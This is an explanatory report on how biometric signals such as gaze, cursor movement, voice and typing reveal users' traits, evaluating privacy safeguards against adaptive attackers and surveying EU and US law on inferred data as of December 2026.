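Leiva and colleagues, who estimated age and sex from mouse movements, suggest that browsers ask for permission before a website tracks the cursor, or limit tracking to a set number of seconds. The limit would have to be very short, because their classifier needed only about four seconds of movement. Users can't easily block the tracking themselves, because websites can follow the cursor in incognito mode and even with JavaScript turned off.

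Recording gaze less often doesn't necessarily prevent identification. In one of the datasets that David-John and colleagues tested, 18 people looked at panoramic images in a virtual reality headset, and an algorithm identified them from their eye movements 85% of the time. When the researchers kept only every third gaze sample, it still identified them 79% of the time. That left 20 samples a second, or several during a typical fixation.

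Another proposed safeguard is a lensless camera, which replaces the lens with a thin mask that scatters light in a known pattern. The image looks like a meaningless blur to people, but software can still work out where the eye is pointing, so these cameras are often described as privacy-friendly. Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026), in *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, tested that claim by simulating a lensless camera on ordinary eye images of 36 people. They trained an attack on 75 labelled images of each person and tested it on 25 more. It identified the right person 96.7% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the original images and 2.8% for guessing. The blur still preserves differences between people that a trained model can use.

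Six numbers describing the position and brightness of the image were enough to identify people 95.5% of the time. Each person's images came from a single sequence, so the attack may have relied partly on how the headset sat on their face that day, and it might do much worse a week later. However, subtracting the effect of those six numbers barely reduced the attack's accuracy, which was still 95.1%. The simulation also used one fixed mask that the attacker was assumed to know, and a camera with its own secret mask might protect people better.

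### Processing on the device

A phone could transcribe the spoken question about potassium and send only the text, so the company would never receive the sound of the voice. In *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025) recommend protecting speech as early as possible, which in practice means on the device, because this leaves fewer people able to misuse it.

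Deleting the words from a recording does not protect the speaker's traits. In *FeatureSense*, Chhaglani, Gomasta and colleagues (2025) compared four existing methods that let a device listen for sounds such as coughs or alarms without capturing conversations. At the setting they tested, Kirigami, which detects and removes speech, was the best of the four at hiding what people said but the worst at hiding their age, sex and accent.

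Their alternative processes sound on the device and gives apps only simple measures of it, such as its loudness and how its energy is spread across frequencies. The researchers left out pitch, vocal tract resonances and other measures closely tied to the speaker. With the remaining measures, a classifier still recognised 97.1% of the sounds in a collection of city noises and 81.2% in a more varied collection. Half a second of audio took about 10 milliseconds to process.

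Chhaglani and colleagues report 60.6% less leakage about speakers than with earlier methods, but this figure is hard to interpret because their leakage score divides a classifier's accuracy on the protected sound by its accuracy on the raw audio. If a classifier could tell men from women 90% of the time on raw audio, guessing on the protected sound would still score 0.56 instead of zero. The score also covers only age, sex and ethnicity, while the system keeps some measures of voice quality that clinicians use to assess speech. The system could not process spoken questions to an assistant, because it discards the features that carry the words.

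Local processing protects users only if the device also limits what it sends. A phone could analyse a voice, delete the recording and still send the company the label "sounds tired".

### Passing on only events

David-John and colleagues propose a "gatekeeper" that sits between the eye tracker and the apps. An app could learn how many times, or for how long, the user looked at a certain rectangle on the screen, but it would not get the raw eye positions. Apple says its headset is stricter and passes on only what the wearer selects. *EyeSpy* (Maynard, Amjad and colleagues, 2026), however, lists the Meta Quest Pro and the Varjo XR-4 as giving apps raw gaze data, subject to permission prompts or system settings.

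The gatekeeper is meant to stop apps from identifying users, but it does much less to hide what users are thinking about. An app that can query how long someone looked at the words "cardiac arrest" can guess that they are worried. The design also assumes that the headset maker is trustworthy, so if the same company makes the assistant, the gatekeeper protects the user from other companies' apps but not from the assistant.

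Vimalkanth and Mitra measured how much coarser gaze data protects privacy. They divided the possible gaze directions into 128 cells and gave the attacker only the cell that contained the user's gaze direction.

| What the attacker receives | People correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Ordinary eye image | 97.7% |
| Simulated lensless image | 96.7% |
| Exact gaze direction | 72.6% |
| Distance and direction from the centre of the cell | 62.1% |
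| Cell only | 38.1% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 2.8% |

Passing on only the cell nearly halved the identification rate and increased the average error in gaze direction only from 7.14 to 7.43 degrees. The increase was small partly because the gaze estimates were already poor. The cells were six or seven degrees across, about the size of the existing error. With a tracker accurate to one degree, the same rounding would lose much more accuracy. The remainder, shown in the fourth row of the table, also matters to designers, because a device might log it for calibration without anyone realising that it helps to identify the user.

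Blocking access to gaze data does not stop all indirect leakage. Maynard and colleagues found that other information available to apps can reveal where someone is looking.

### Noise in the cursor's path

Some applications need the detailed signal, so researchers have tried altering it instead. Leiva and colleagues built a browser extension that adds a false cursor position after each real one, a random distance away and with a slightly altered time. Displacements of up to a quarter of a pixel, too small to see, were enough to make their classifier no more accurate than guessing.

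They then retrained the classifier on noisy data, with displacements of up to a whole pixel.

| Test | AUC for age group | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Original movements | 0.712 | 0.650 |
| Noise added, classifier not retrained | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Noise added, classifier retrained | 0.607 | 0.631 |

After retraining, the classifier regained about half of its original advantage over guessing for age and nearly nine-tenths for sex. The result for sex is hard to reconcile with Leiva and colleagues' description of the noise as a robust countermeasure. The test included so few people that even the remaining drop for age could be due to chance.

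The first test was misleading because noise of a quarter of a pixel can't hide whether a hand moves slowly or overshoots its target. The classifier probably failed because the extra positions made the recordings unlike anything in its training data. After training on enough noisy recordings, it could learn to ignore the noise.

A defence therefore has to be tested against an adaptive attacker, who would retrain in the same way. An ordinary company that profiled its visitors could do this, since it would notice if its estimates became useless and could install the same public extension to produce new training data. It might not even need to retrain, because the real positions are still in the record and browsers mark events that a script has generated. Leiva and colleagues expect new ways around their method to appear.

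### Differential privacy for gaze

Differential privacy is a way of adding noise that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Privacy for Eye-Tracking Data*, explain why even averages need this protection. Suppose five people read an answer about potassium, and a researcher publishes only that they looked at the words "cardiac arrest" for an average of 2.4 seconds. Someone who knows that four of them averaged one second can work out that the fifth looked for eight seconds (12 seconds in total, minus 4). Liu and colleagues prove that the same subtraction works on heatmaps of where a group looked, which many researchers assume are anonymous.

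To prevent this, the researcher adds random noise to the result before publishing it. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be the procedure that computes the result and adds the noise. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Under differential privacy, changing one person's record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0.1, the increase is at most about 11%, so the published result reveals very little about any one person. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. Liu and colleagues use a slightly looser version of the definition and give 1 as an example of good privacy and 3 as an example of acceptable privacy.

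Adding noise to a shared heatmap or dataset of eye data protects the people who contributed to it. It doesn't stop a company from learning a general pattern, such as how anxious people look at pictures, and applying it to a new user. To protect the user of an assistant, the noise has to go into that person's data before the company gets it. This takes far more noise, because the data hasn't been combined with other people's.

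Steil and colleagues tested a similar safeguard on the eye movements of twenty people reading a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in a virtual reality headset. They reduced the recordings to 52 measures, such as the length of fixations, each calculated over 30 seconds. They added noise to every measure in proportion to the widest range found among the participants. They tested whether classifiers could still detect the reader's sex or identity, which they wanted to hide, and the type of document, which a reading assistant might need.

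With ε set to 15, a classifier trained on noisy data detected sex barely better than chance. It identified the type of document about 55% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Classifiers trained on clean data identified the document type about 70% of the time, but the reader only 6.4% of the time, close to the 5% expected by chance. However, Steil and colleagues tested reader identification only with an attacker who had trained on clean data. The first cursor test had the same weakness, so an attacker who retrained on noisy data might well identify more people.

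The formal guarantee is also very weak at this setting. When ε is 15, one person's data could make a result up to e^15, or about 3.3 million, times as likely. The ε values for separate measures add up, so 52 measures at 15 each give a total of 780. The limited protection came from the noise making these particular classifiers less accurate. A meaningful guarantee would need much more noise, which would make the reading assistant work less well.

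Eye data is especially hard to protect because successive samples are so similar. During a fixation of a fifth of a second, a tracker running at 120 samples a second records 24 almost identical positions. If a system adds independent random noise to each position, averaging the 24 removes about four-fifths of that noise. Steil and colleagues warn that smoothing would easily undo noise added to raw gaze, which is why they used summary measures. But those measures also overlapped, since neighbouring 30-second windows usually shared most of their data. Differential privacy can handle repeated releases by adding up the privacy lost in each one, but the total becomes large over a long recording. Vimalkanth and Mitra mention later methods that account for the similarity between samples.

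David-John and colleagues later added a large amount of random noise, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, to raw gaze data, without a formal privacy guarantee. Identification accuracy for the 18 people fell from 85% to 30%, still well above the 6% expected by chance. Estimates of how long people looked at part of a picture were off by only 36 milliseconds, perhaps because the noise changed where people seemed to look but not when.

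Predicting where the eyes would be a tenth of a second later was harder. On another dataset, the average error rose from 4.3 to 9.5 degrees, but retraining the prediction model on noisy data reduced it to 5.4. This helps developers, but attackers can retrain their models too. David-John and colleagues tested only one method of identification, and they expect newer ones to require new defences.

### Changing the voice and keeping the words

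Voice anonymisation software changes the voice in speech but keeps the words. As Bäckström and colleagues explain, most systems first separate the signal into parts, such as the speech sounds, the intonation and the speaker's identity. They can then replace or distort one part and keep the others. In practice the parts overlap. A system that copies the original intonation so that a question still sounds like a question may also copy some of the speaker's habits of speech.

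*Emotionless* (Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle, 2019), an early example, converted actors' happy and angry speech into neutral speech to hide emotion rather than identity. The accuracy of an existing emotion classifier fell by 96%, but a speech recogniser got about 35% of the words in the converted speech wrong. At that error rate, a question about lisinopril could easily be transcribed as a question about something else. The 96% figure probably overstates the protection, because the classifier had not been retrained on converted speech.

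Much of the later work centres on the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a recurring contest for anonymisation systems. It has mainly measured privacy by the equal error rate. An attacker's software decides whether two recordings come from the same speaker. The evaluators set its cutoff so that it wrongly accepts different speakers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the same speaker. This shared error rate is the score, and a score of 50% means the attacker does no better than guessing.

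Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *VoxGuard*, argue that this average can hide serious breaches. They tested one of the baseline systems from the 2024 challenge on real speech. Their attacker had a copy of the anonymiser and used it to retrain the software that compares voices. The attacker compared a new recording either with the average of a person's earlier recordings or with the closest one.

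| Attack | Equal error rate | Same-speaker pairs found when 1 in 10,000 different-speaker pairs is wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 30 earlier recordings, averaged | 36.3% | 0.18% |
| 30 earlier recordings, closest one | 35.1% | 18.8% |
| 200 earlier recordings, closest one | 20.8% | 52.8% |

The second attack finds a hundred times as many matches that are almost certainly right as the first, although the two have similarly poor equal error rates. An attacker who doesn't mind whom they expose can act on only those matches and ignore the rest. With 200 recordings, which a regular user of a voice assistant could produce in a few weeks, more than half of the matches are that certain.

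The exact percentages are uncertain because an error rate of one in 10,000 amounts to only about five wrong matches in a test of this size. The percentages also count pairs of recordings, so they don't show how many different people were exposed.

Even a failed match can reveal something about who is speaking. Suppose an attacker has recordings of 1,024 people and can only narrow a voice down to the 32 most similar. Bäckström and colleagues would count this as revealing 5 of the 10 bits needed to identify the speaker. They also found that linguistic style helped to identify people more than pitch did, and this style remains if an anonymiser changes the voice but not the words.

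Hiding identity does little for someone who is logged in to an assistant. The baseline system also hid traits poorly. Tsaprazlis and colleagues report that simple trained classifiers detected sex and accent almost perfectly in the anonymised speech. The test design may explain part of this result, since the researchers picked replacement voices with particular attributes. But hiding who is speaking does not require changing the speaker's apparent sex or accent.

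### Typing and body movement

Typing should be the easiest signal to protect, because an assistant needs the text but has little use for its timing. An app could keep keystrokes on the device and transmit only the finished text when the user presses "send", so the company would receive neither the typing rhythm nor the deleted words. Suggestions that appear as the user types would then have to be generated on the device or removed.

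Adding a random delay to each key would work less well. Even if the delays varied by 50 milliseconds, their average over a thousand keystrokes would vary by only about 2 milliseconds. The user's typical typing speed, which helps to reveal their age, would therefore still be clear.

Movement in virtual reality is harder to protect because other people's headsets need to show where a user's hands are. Software could give every user the same height, but the Beat Saber players were recognisable mostly by how they moved. Protecting one sensor at a time may not help much. Maynard and colleagues cite research on gaze and motion in which people remained identifiable when only some data streams were protected. A headset that blurs gaze but shares exact hand movements could likewise leave its user identifiable.

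### Letting users see and correct the estimate

A system can show users what it infers about them instead of blocking the inference. Chen and colleagues found estimates of users' age, sex, education and socioeconomic status inside Llama 2, and built a dashboard that displays these estimates beside the conversation and updates them as it continues. Users can also change an estimate, which changes the model's answers. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates and felt more in control, and some used the dashboard to expose biased answers.

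Letting users see and correct what a model has inferred about them deals with secrecy better than any of the other safeguards. A nurse who gets an oversimplified answer about potassium could see that the model had assumed she had little education, and correct the mistake. Adding noise as a safeguard would only have made that mistake more likely.

But the dashboard may be inaccurate for real people, because Chen and colleagues trained its probes on AI-written users. It also covered only four traits, and a user who sees four reasonable estimates might assume that there are no others. As with Amazon's files on Alexa users, a missing label would be weak evidence that the system had not inferred the trait. Only someone with access to the company's systems could check that a dashboard was complete.

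Correcting an estimate can also reduce the user's privacy. Someone who changes "under 30" to "62" gives the company their real age in place of a guess. If a system correctly infers that someone has a tremor, that person has nothing to correct and would be better served by a button that deletes the estimate and stops the system from making it again. Google's opt-out from ad personalisation came close to this, at least for the labels that users could see.

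### When the private fact is also the useful one

According to Steil and colleagues, noise works only if it is larger than the differences that reveal the private fact and smaller than the differences that the useful task depends on. Their experiment left some room between the two, because eye movements differ more between reading a comic and reading a textbook than between men and women.

Noise that hides users' expertise from an assistant also prevents it from adapting to that expertise. For example, an assistant can't explain potassium simply to a patient and technically to a nurse if it can't tell them apart. Similarly, it can't wait for someone who speaks slowly if a filter has removed their pauses.

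Designers can still choose who receives the estimate of a user's expertise. A phone could make the estimate itself and request either a simple or a technical answer from the company's model, but the request would reveal the estimate. The phone could instead request both answers every time and show only one, which would roughly double the computation for each question.

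## Privacy and AI law on inferred information

Suppose a company sells schools a tutoring assistant for tablets. A 12-year-old works through fractions with a digital pen, types comments and sometimes asks for help aloud. The assistant estimates from her pen strokes that she is two years behind in maths. It also infers frustration from her typing rhythm and ethnicity from her accent. The law protects her ethnicity most strictly and her maths level least, although the maths estimate is probably the most likely to affect her schooling.

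### Personal data and profiling under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions and estimates. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled on a request by Peter Nowak, an Irish trainee accountant, to see his marked exam paper. The Court held that his answers were his personal data because they reflected what he knew, and that a handwritten paper also contained information about his handwriting. It held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data too.

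A maths level estimated from pen strokes is much like an examiner's comment, so the pupil or her parents could ask for a copy. Getting the estimate corrected would be harder. The Court noted that the right to correct data does not let a candidate change wrong answers after the exam, and there is no agreed true value against which to check an estimate such as "two years behind".

All three estimates also count as profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates things such as a person's performance at work, health, interests or behaviour. Profiling is legal, but the company needs a lawful basis and has to tell people about it. It must also respect purpose limitation, which means it can't collect data for one purpose and reuse it for an incompatible one. Using the pupil's maths level to choose her next exercise is part of tutoring, but selling it to a company that advertises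 private lessons is a different purpose. Nautsch and colleagues call this kind of reuse "function creep". They also point out that the GDPR requires a written assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk.

Stricter rules apply if an automated estimate effectively makes an important decision. In 2023 the Court held that a credit agency's score can be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. By the same reasoning, the rules might cover the assistant's estimate if a school relied on it almost entirely to move pupils to a lower maths set, but they would not apply if the estimate were used to pick the next exercise.

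The GDPR's strictest rules cover special categories of data, including ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company can process these only under one of ten exceptions, such as explicit consent. Frustration and maths ability are not special categories. Biometric data is one only when it is processed to identify someone. The strict rules would therefore apply if the assistant used typing rhythm to check that the right pupil was taking a test, but not if it used the same rhythm to detect frustration.

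### When data reveals a sensitive fact indirectly

In C-184/20 (August 2022), the Court of Justice of the EU held that publishing personal data counts as processing a special category even if the data reveals the sensitive fact only indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. The authorities published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner, and a reader could often work out the person's sexual orientation from that name. A company that infers ethnicity from accent might argue that it has only made a guess, and this is the main ruling against that argument.

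Later rulings went further. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it held that online orders for non-prescription medicines were health data, even though customers might have been buying for someone else.

After these rulings, the company could hardly defend the ethnicity label by saying it was uncertain. The rulings would probably also cover a flag for suspected Parkinson's based on someone's typing, even though most such flags would be wrong.

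It is less clear whether a recording belongs to a special category before anyone infers anything from it. Nautsch and colleagues wrote in 2019 that speech data is "likely to qualify as *sensitive data*", because researchers have used it to estimate ethnicity, health and sexual preference. On that view, the company behind a voice assistant would need explicit consent or another exception to process a spoken question about fractions. A narrower view is that the strict rules apply only once a company analyses the voice for such a trait. This reading is more practical but fits poorly with the Meta ruling, under which the company's aim is irrelevant. None of these rulings concerned voice recordings.

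### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission nearly proposed reversing C-184/20. A leaked draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, limited special categories to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait. According to PYMNTS, the draft excluded information derived by an "intellectual operation" such as comparison or deduction, which is almost the same phrase the Court had used to describe the inferences it was protecting.

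Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package* explains that a statement such as "I am Muslim" would have kept its protection, while a pattern of website visits would have lost it. The tutoring company could then have treated its ethnicity label as ordinary personal data. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, objected to the change. It gave the example of a courier firm that tracks its employees' work phones and notices that one employee regularly visits a health clinic. The firm could have kept the suspected illness on file and considered it when deciding on promotions.

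The Commission deleted this change before publishing the proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*. The chair of the EU's group of data protection authorities was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

EU member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The journalist Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. They would allow companies to use some sensitive data, with safeguards, for training AI models and for biometric verification. This might help a company train a speech model on recordings of pupils, but it would not clearly permit the company to label each pupil's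 ethnicity.

The privacy group noyb complains in *AI* that the member states are creating "massive loopholes for AI". But Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) had earlier criticised them for resisting the Commission's reforms, arguing that regulators recognise no meaningful limit to what counts as personal data. The European Parliament had not agreed its position when White reported on the vote, and negotiations can't start until it does. The GDPR and C-184/20 therefore still apply unchanged in December 2026.

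### Emotions and intentions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules for particular uses of AI. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify anyone.

The choice of signal therefore affects whether the emotion rules apply. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, treat inferring emotion from how someone types as using biometric data, but not inferring it from what they wrote. The rules would apply if the assistant concluded that the pupil was frustrated from the way she hit the keys, but not if it concluded this from her typing "I hate fractions". The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court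 can settle what the Act means.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban mentions only emotions, but the Commission interprets it as covering intentions too. The Commission also applies it to systems that infer students' interest and attention, which many designers of educational software would not think of as emotions. A school is allowed to track students' eyes in an online exam to see whether they are looking at forbidden material, but not to detect anxiety.

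Danry and colleagues' reading assistant looked for signs of difficulty in people's gaze. A classroom version would be a borderline case, because difficulty is close to attention but isn't an emotion.

The ban also depends on who chose the system. The guidelines allow a language-learning app to recognise emotions when people choose to use it themselves, but not when a school requires students to use it. By the same reasoning, a parent could buy the tutoring assistant for use at home and let it detect frustration from typing.

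Physical states such as pain and fatigue are not emotions under the Act, and the guidelines add that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition. A school assistant could therefore infer from typing rhythm that a pupil is tired but not that she is fed up. A classifier may not reliably distinguish the two, so a company might be tempted to choose the lawful label. The Commission warns against similarly relabelling an emotion as an "attitude".

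The rule most relevant to ethnicity is a ban on using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. This ban applies beyond schools and workplaces. The guidelines give the example of a system that "claims to be capable" of inferring race from a voice, so a company could not defend itself by arguing that its system doesn't work. The list includes race but not ethnic origin, though a court would probably treat many ethnic labels as racial. Recognising an accent only to improve transcription is different, because it need not assign the speaker to a racial group.

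| What the assistant infers | School requires it | Parent buys it for home |
|---|---|---|
| Maths level from pen strokes | Legal; high-risk rules from December 2027 | Probably no specific AI Act rules |
| Frustration from typing rhythm | Illegal | Legal with notice; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Frustration from typed words | Outside the emotion rules | Outside the emotion rules |
| Tiredness from typing rhythm | Outside the emotion rules | Outside the emotion rules |
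| Race from accent | Illegal | Illegal |

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that an inference the AI Act doesn't ban can still be illegal under the GDPR. For example, a company that detected people's tiredness from their typing without telling them would break the GDPR's transparency rules.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The bans on emotion recognition and racial categorisation have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use a permitted emotion recognition or biometric categorisation system have had to tell the people exposed to it. The National Law Review says the recent delay to other parts of the Act did not affect this duty.

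The delay applies to high-risk systems, which need risk management, good training data, records and human oversight. The Act counts emotion recognition as high-risk wherever it is legal. In education, high-risk systems also include those that evaluate learning outcomes, even when the results are used to steer a student's learning, and those that assess what level of education someone should receive. The tutoring assistant's estimate of maths level fits this description well. The Act exempts some systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people.

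The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that has become law, applies these high-risk duties from 2 December 2027. They won't apply to systems already on the market by then unless the design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, which would presumably include state schools, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A tutoring assistant that a state school buys now could therefore estimate pupils' ability for more than three years before the duties apply to it.

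A school can use a general-purpose assistant as a tutor even if its maker never intended that. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's draft guidance would require makers of multi-purpose systems either to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts or to meet the high-risk duties. Such an exclusion may protect the maker more than the pupil, because a school could still use the assistant as a tutor.

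### California and Illinois

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the pupil's rights would depend largely on her state. The California Consumer Privacy Act explicitly covers inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, intelligence, abilities or aptitudes. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences even if the business generated them itself. But the law doesn't cover public schools, and it covers only businesses that are larger or handle a lot of personal data.

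California's definition of biometric information includes "keystroke patterns or rhythms" that contain identifying information. DeepSeek's old privacy policy used the same four words, so its lawyers may have copied the legal category without describing what the company did. California counts ethnicity and health as sensitive information, but not maths ability. People can limit how a business uses their sensitive information, but only if the business handles it to infer characteristics about someone.

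New California rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026. From January 2027, businesses that let a system replace human judgement in significant decisions, such as admission to a course or expulsion, must give people notice and usually a way to opt out. Choosing a student's next exercise would not count as a significant decision. The rules separately require a risk assessment when a business systematically observes its students or employees to infer things such as their ability, aptitude or behaviour. This is one of the few rules anywhere that directly addresses estimates of expertise, though it requires only an assessment, not the student's agreement.

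An older California law on educational software also bars companies serving schools from building a profile of a pupil except for school purposes. It would probably allow the assistant to estimate a pupil's maths level for the teacher but not for an advertiser. The same rule applies whether the estimate came from pen strokes or from wrong answers.

Illinois requires written notice and consent before a company collects a voiceprint, and lets people sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Its list of biometric identifiers doesn't include typing rhythm and expressly excludes writing samples. In a 2022 case about a McDonald's drive-through, a customer alleged that the voice assistant analysed pitch and other features to infer customers' age, sex, accent and national origin. The judge let the claim proceed because the system might have collected a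 voiceprint, but did not decide that inferring an accent was itself illegal. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Meta in a case about faces, holding that the Illinois law doesn't cover data that can't identify anyone. If judges apply the same reasoning to voices, an AI tutor that infers a pupil's ethnicity from speech but keeps nothing that could identify the pupil might not be covered either.

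### Health data and neural data

Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further for health. It covers health information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning, and requires consent to collect it unless the collection is necessary for a service the person asked for. People can also sue over violations. The act would probably cover a tremor inferred from typing, but not ordinary frustration. It excludes records covered by federal law on student privacy, so it might not protect the pupil at school.

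Several states have passed laws on neural data, but these laws don't cover most signals from speech, typing, gaze and touch. California protects measurements of a person's central or peripheral nervous system, but not information "inferred from nonneural information". Montana specifically excludes downstream effects such as pupil dilation and movement. Colorado covers neural data only when a company uses it to identify someone, and Connecticut covers only data from the central nervous system.

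California's law might cover a wristband that reads electrical signals in the arm's nerves and muscles, but it would not cover a camera watching the same hand gesture, even though a system could infer much the same information from either.

The proposed federal MIND Act is broader. Senators introduced it in September 2025 to have the Federal Trade Commission study how to regulate neural data and related data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements and voice analysis. The study would lead to a report and recommendations rather than an immediate ban. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, also covers data such as eye movements when someone uses it to infer mental states. It isn't binding, though governments may follow it when they write new laws.

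### Expertise falls between the protected categories

None of these laws treats expertise as sensitive in itself, with good reason. Schools, employers and doctors constantly have to judge what people know, and requiring explicit consent for every such judgement would make teaching impractical. But lawmakers mostly had in mind judgements based on answers and conversations rather than on signals such as pen pressure.

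The law protects inferences about expertise most strongly in schools, through the AI Act's high-risk rules and California's rules on students. An adult who uses an AI search engine at home has much less protection. In Europe, an estimate that someone knows little about medicine is personal data under the GDPR's general rules, but it is not special category data unless it also reveals something like an illness. It also does not count as emotion recognition, however the company obtained it.

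The EU AI Act treats intent differently from expertise because its definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. Hadar and colleagues' model used eye movements to identify which question a reader had in mind. If that counts as an intention, a company using such a model would have to notify users now and meet the high-risk duties from December 2027. Estimating readers' expertise from the same eye movements would trigger neither requirement. Under the guidelines, intentions should be understood broadly, but the examples given are mostly about emotions or violence, so it is unclear whether intentions include what someone wants to look up. If they do, the law would regulate intent more strictly than expertise, even though users expect search engines to estimate intent.

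The gap matters because an estimate of expertise can be a proxy for a protected trait, for example when a system mistakes a speech disorder for a lack of knowledge. The company would have stored only the estimate. Under C-184/20, the person might argue that the estimate indirectly revealed a disability, but they would first have to find out about it. Discrimination law may also help if such estimates disadvantage a protected group, but someone would have to detect the pattern.

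### Enforcement over voice assistants

The best-known cases about voice assistants are about recordings.

| Case | Payment | What was at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Alexa, US (2023) | $25 million | Keeping children's recordings and failing to delete data |
| Apple's Siri, US (2025) | $95 million | Recording people by accident |
| Google, Texas (2025) | $1.375 billion for several claims | Voiceprints, among other data |
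| Google Assistant, US (2026) | $68 million | Recording people by accident |
| Budapest Bank, Hungary (2022) | 250 million forints (about €650,000) | Inferring callers' emotions |

The US government accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings for years and using them to improve Alexa. Lawsuits against Apple and Google claimed that their assistants had started recording without being activated. Some users said they had seen advertisements for things they had mentioned in private, but this would be an inference from what they said, not how they sounded. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Texas accused Google of collecting voiceprints without consent, which is a complaint about identification.

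The closest case to this subject involved Budapest Bank, which used software to estimate callers' emotions from recordings of customer service calls, partly so that staff could call unhappy customers back. Hungary's data protection authority found that the bank had not properly informed callers or weighed their interests against its own, and fined it under the GDPR years before the AI Act's emotion rules applied. Under the AI Act, the bank could still analyse customers' emotions if it met the duties for such systems, but it could not analyse the emotions of its call centre staff.

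Companies may still be making inferences despite this lack of cases about them. An accidental recording is relatively easy to discover, because users can find it in their account history or a contractor who has heard it can tell a journalist. Users have no similar way to discover that a system has judged them to be anxious or poorly educated. Settlement size is also a poor guide to how harmful the conduct was, since it depends on the number of users and the damages each law allows.

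### Laws that call for inference

Some laws encourage companies to infer more about their users. Since July 2025, the UK has required sites with pornography and some other harmful content to use highly effective age checks, which can include estimating age from a face. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. These platforms can't accept only government identity documents as proof of age, which makes estimating age more attractive. Companies can also estimate age from behaviour, as OpenAI does to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18.

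The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors but does not oblige them to process extra personal data to find out who is a minor. Estimating age from a voice is legal under the AI Act, because age isn't on the list of banned categories, but it may count as biometric categorisation and so require notice.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a procedure for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A similar California law took effect in January 2026. These laws mainly concern what people say, so an operator could probably comply by analysing users' words, without using their tone of voice or typing rhythm.

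This distinction would matter a lot in a European school. Under the Commission's guidelines, a system meant to detect depression in students does not qualify for the medical exception, so an AI tutor could not look for signs of it in a pupil's voice or keystrokes. If a pupil typed that she wanted to hurt herself, the emotion ban would not prevent the tutor from recognising that and alerting someone. A system limited to words will miss pupils who never say anything, but one that also used keystrokes would probably produce many false alarms, because the evidence for detecting depression from typing is weak.

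Testing for bias can also require sensitive data. To check whether the tutor underestimates pupils with certain accents, the company may need to know some pupils' ethnicity. The AI Act permits the use of special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the July 2026 regulation extended this permission to more companies and systems. The permission does not justify inferring every pupil's ethnicity, because volunteers could provide theirs for a test.

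### Regulating the inference, its use or the collection

Reformers disagree about which step the law should control. Wachter and Mittelstadt's right to reasonable inferences would regulate the inference itself, by making companies justify high-risk inferences before making them. The AI Act's ban on inferring race from biometric data is a stricter version of the same approach. Regulating the inference protects people even if the company never misuses the result, and regardless of where the data came from.

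The main objection to regulating inferences is that they are hard to define and detect. Chen and colleagues found signs that a language model had estimated users' education without being asked, and a ban on such estimates might be impossible to follow. Regulators would also need access to a company's systems to find out what it had inferred. In the United States, companies might challenge such a law as a restriction on speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down, on those grounds, a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors.

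Another approach is to regulate what companies do with an inference. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argues that lists of sensitive data no longer work, because almost any data can reveal something sensitive, and that the law should focus on harm and risk instead. Hosfelt and Shadowen propose that companies use eye-tracking data only for necessary purposes and never sell it or use it for advertising. In their hypothetical example, an advertiser can tell from someone's pupils that they are hesitating over a purchase, and improves the offer to close the sale. A rule about use would prevent this while still letting a headset respond to the wearer's gaze.

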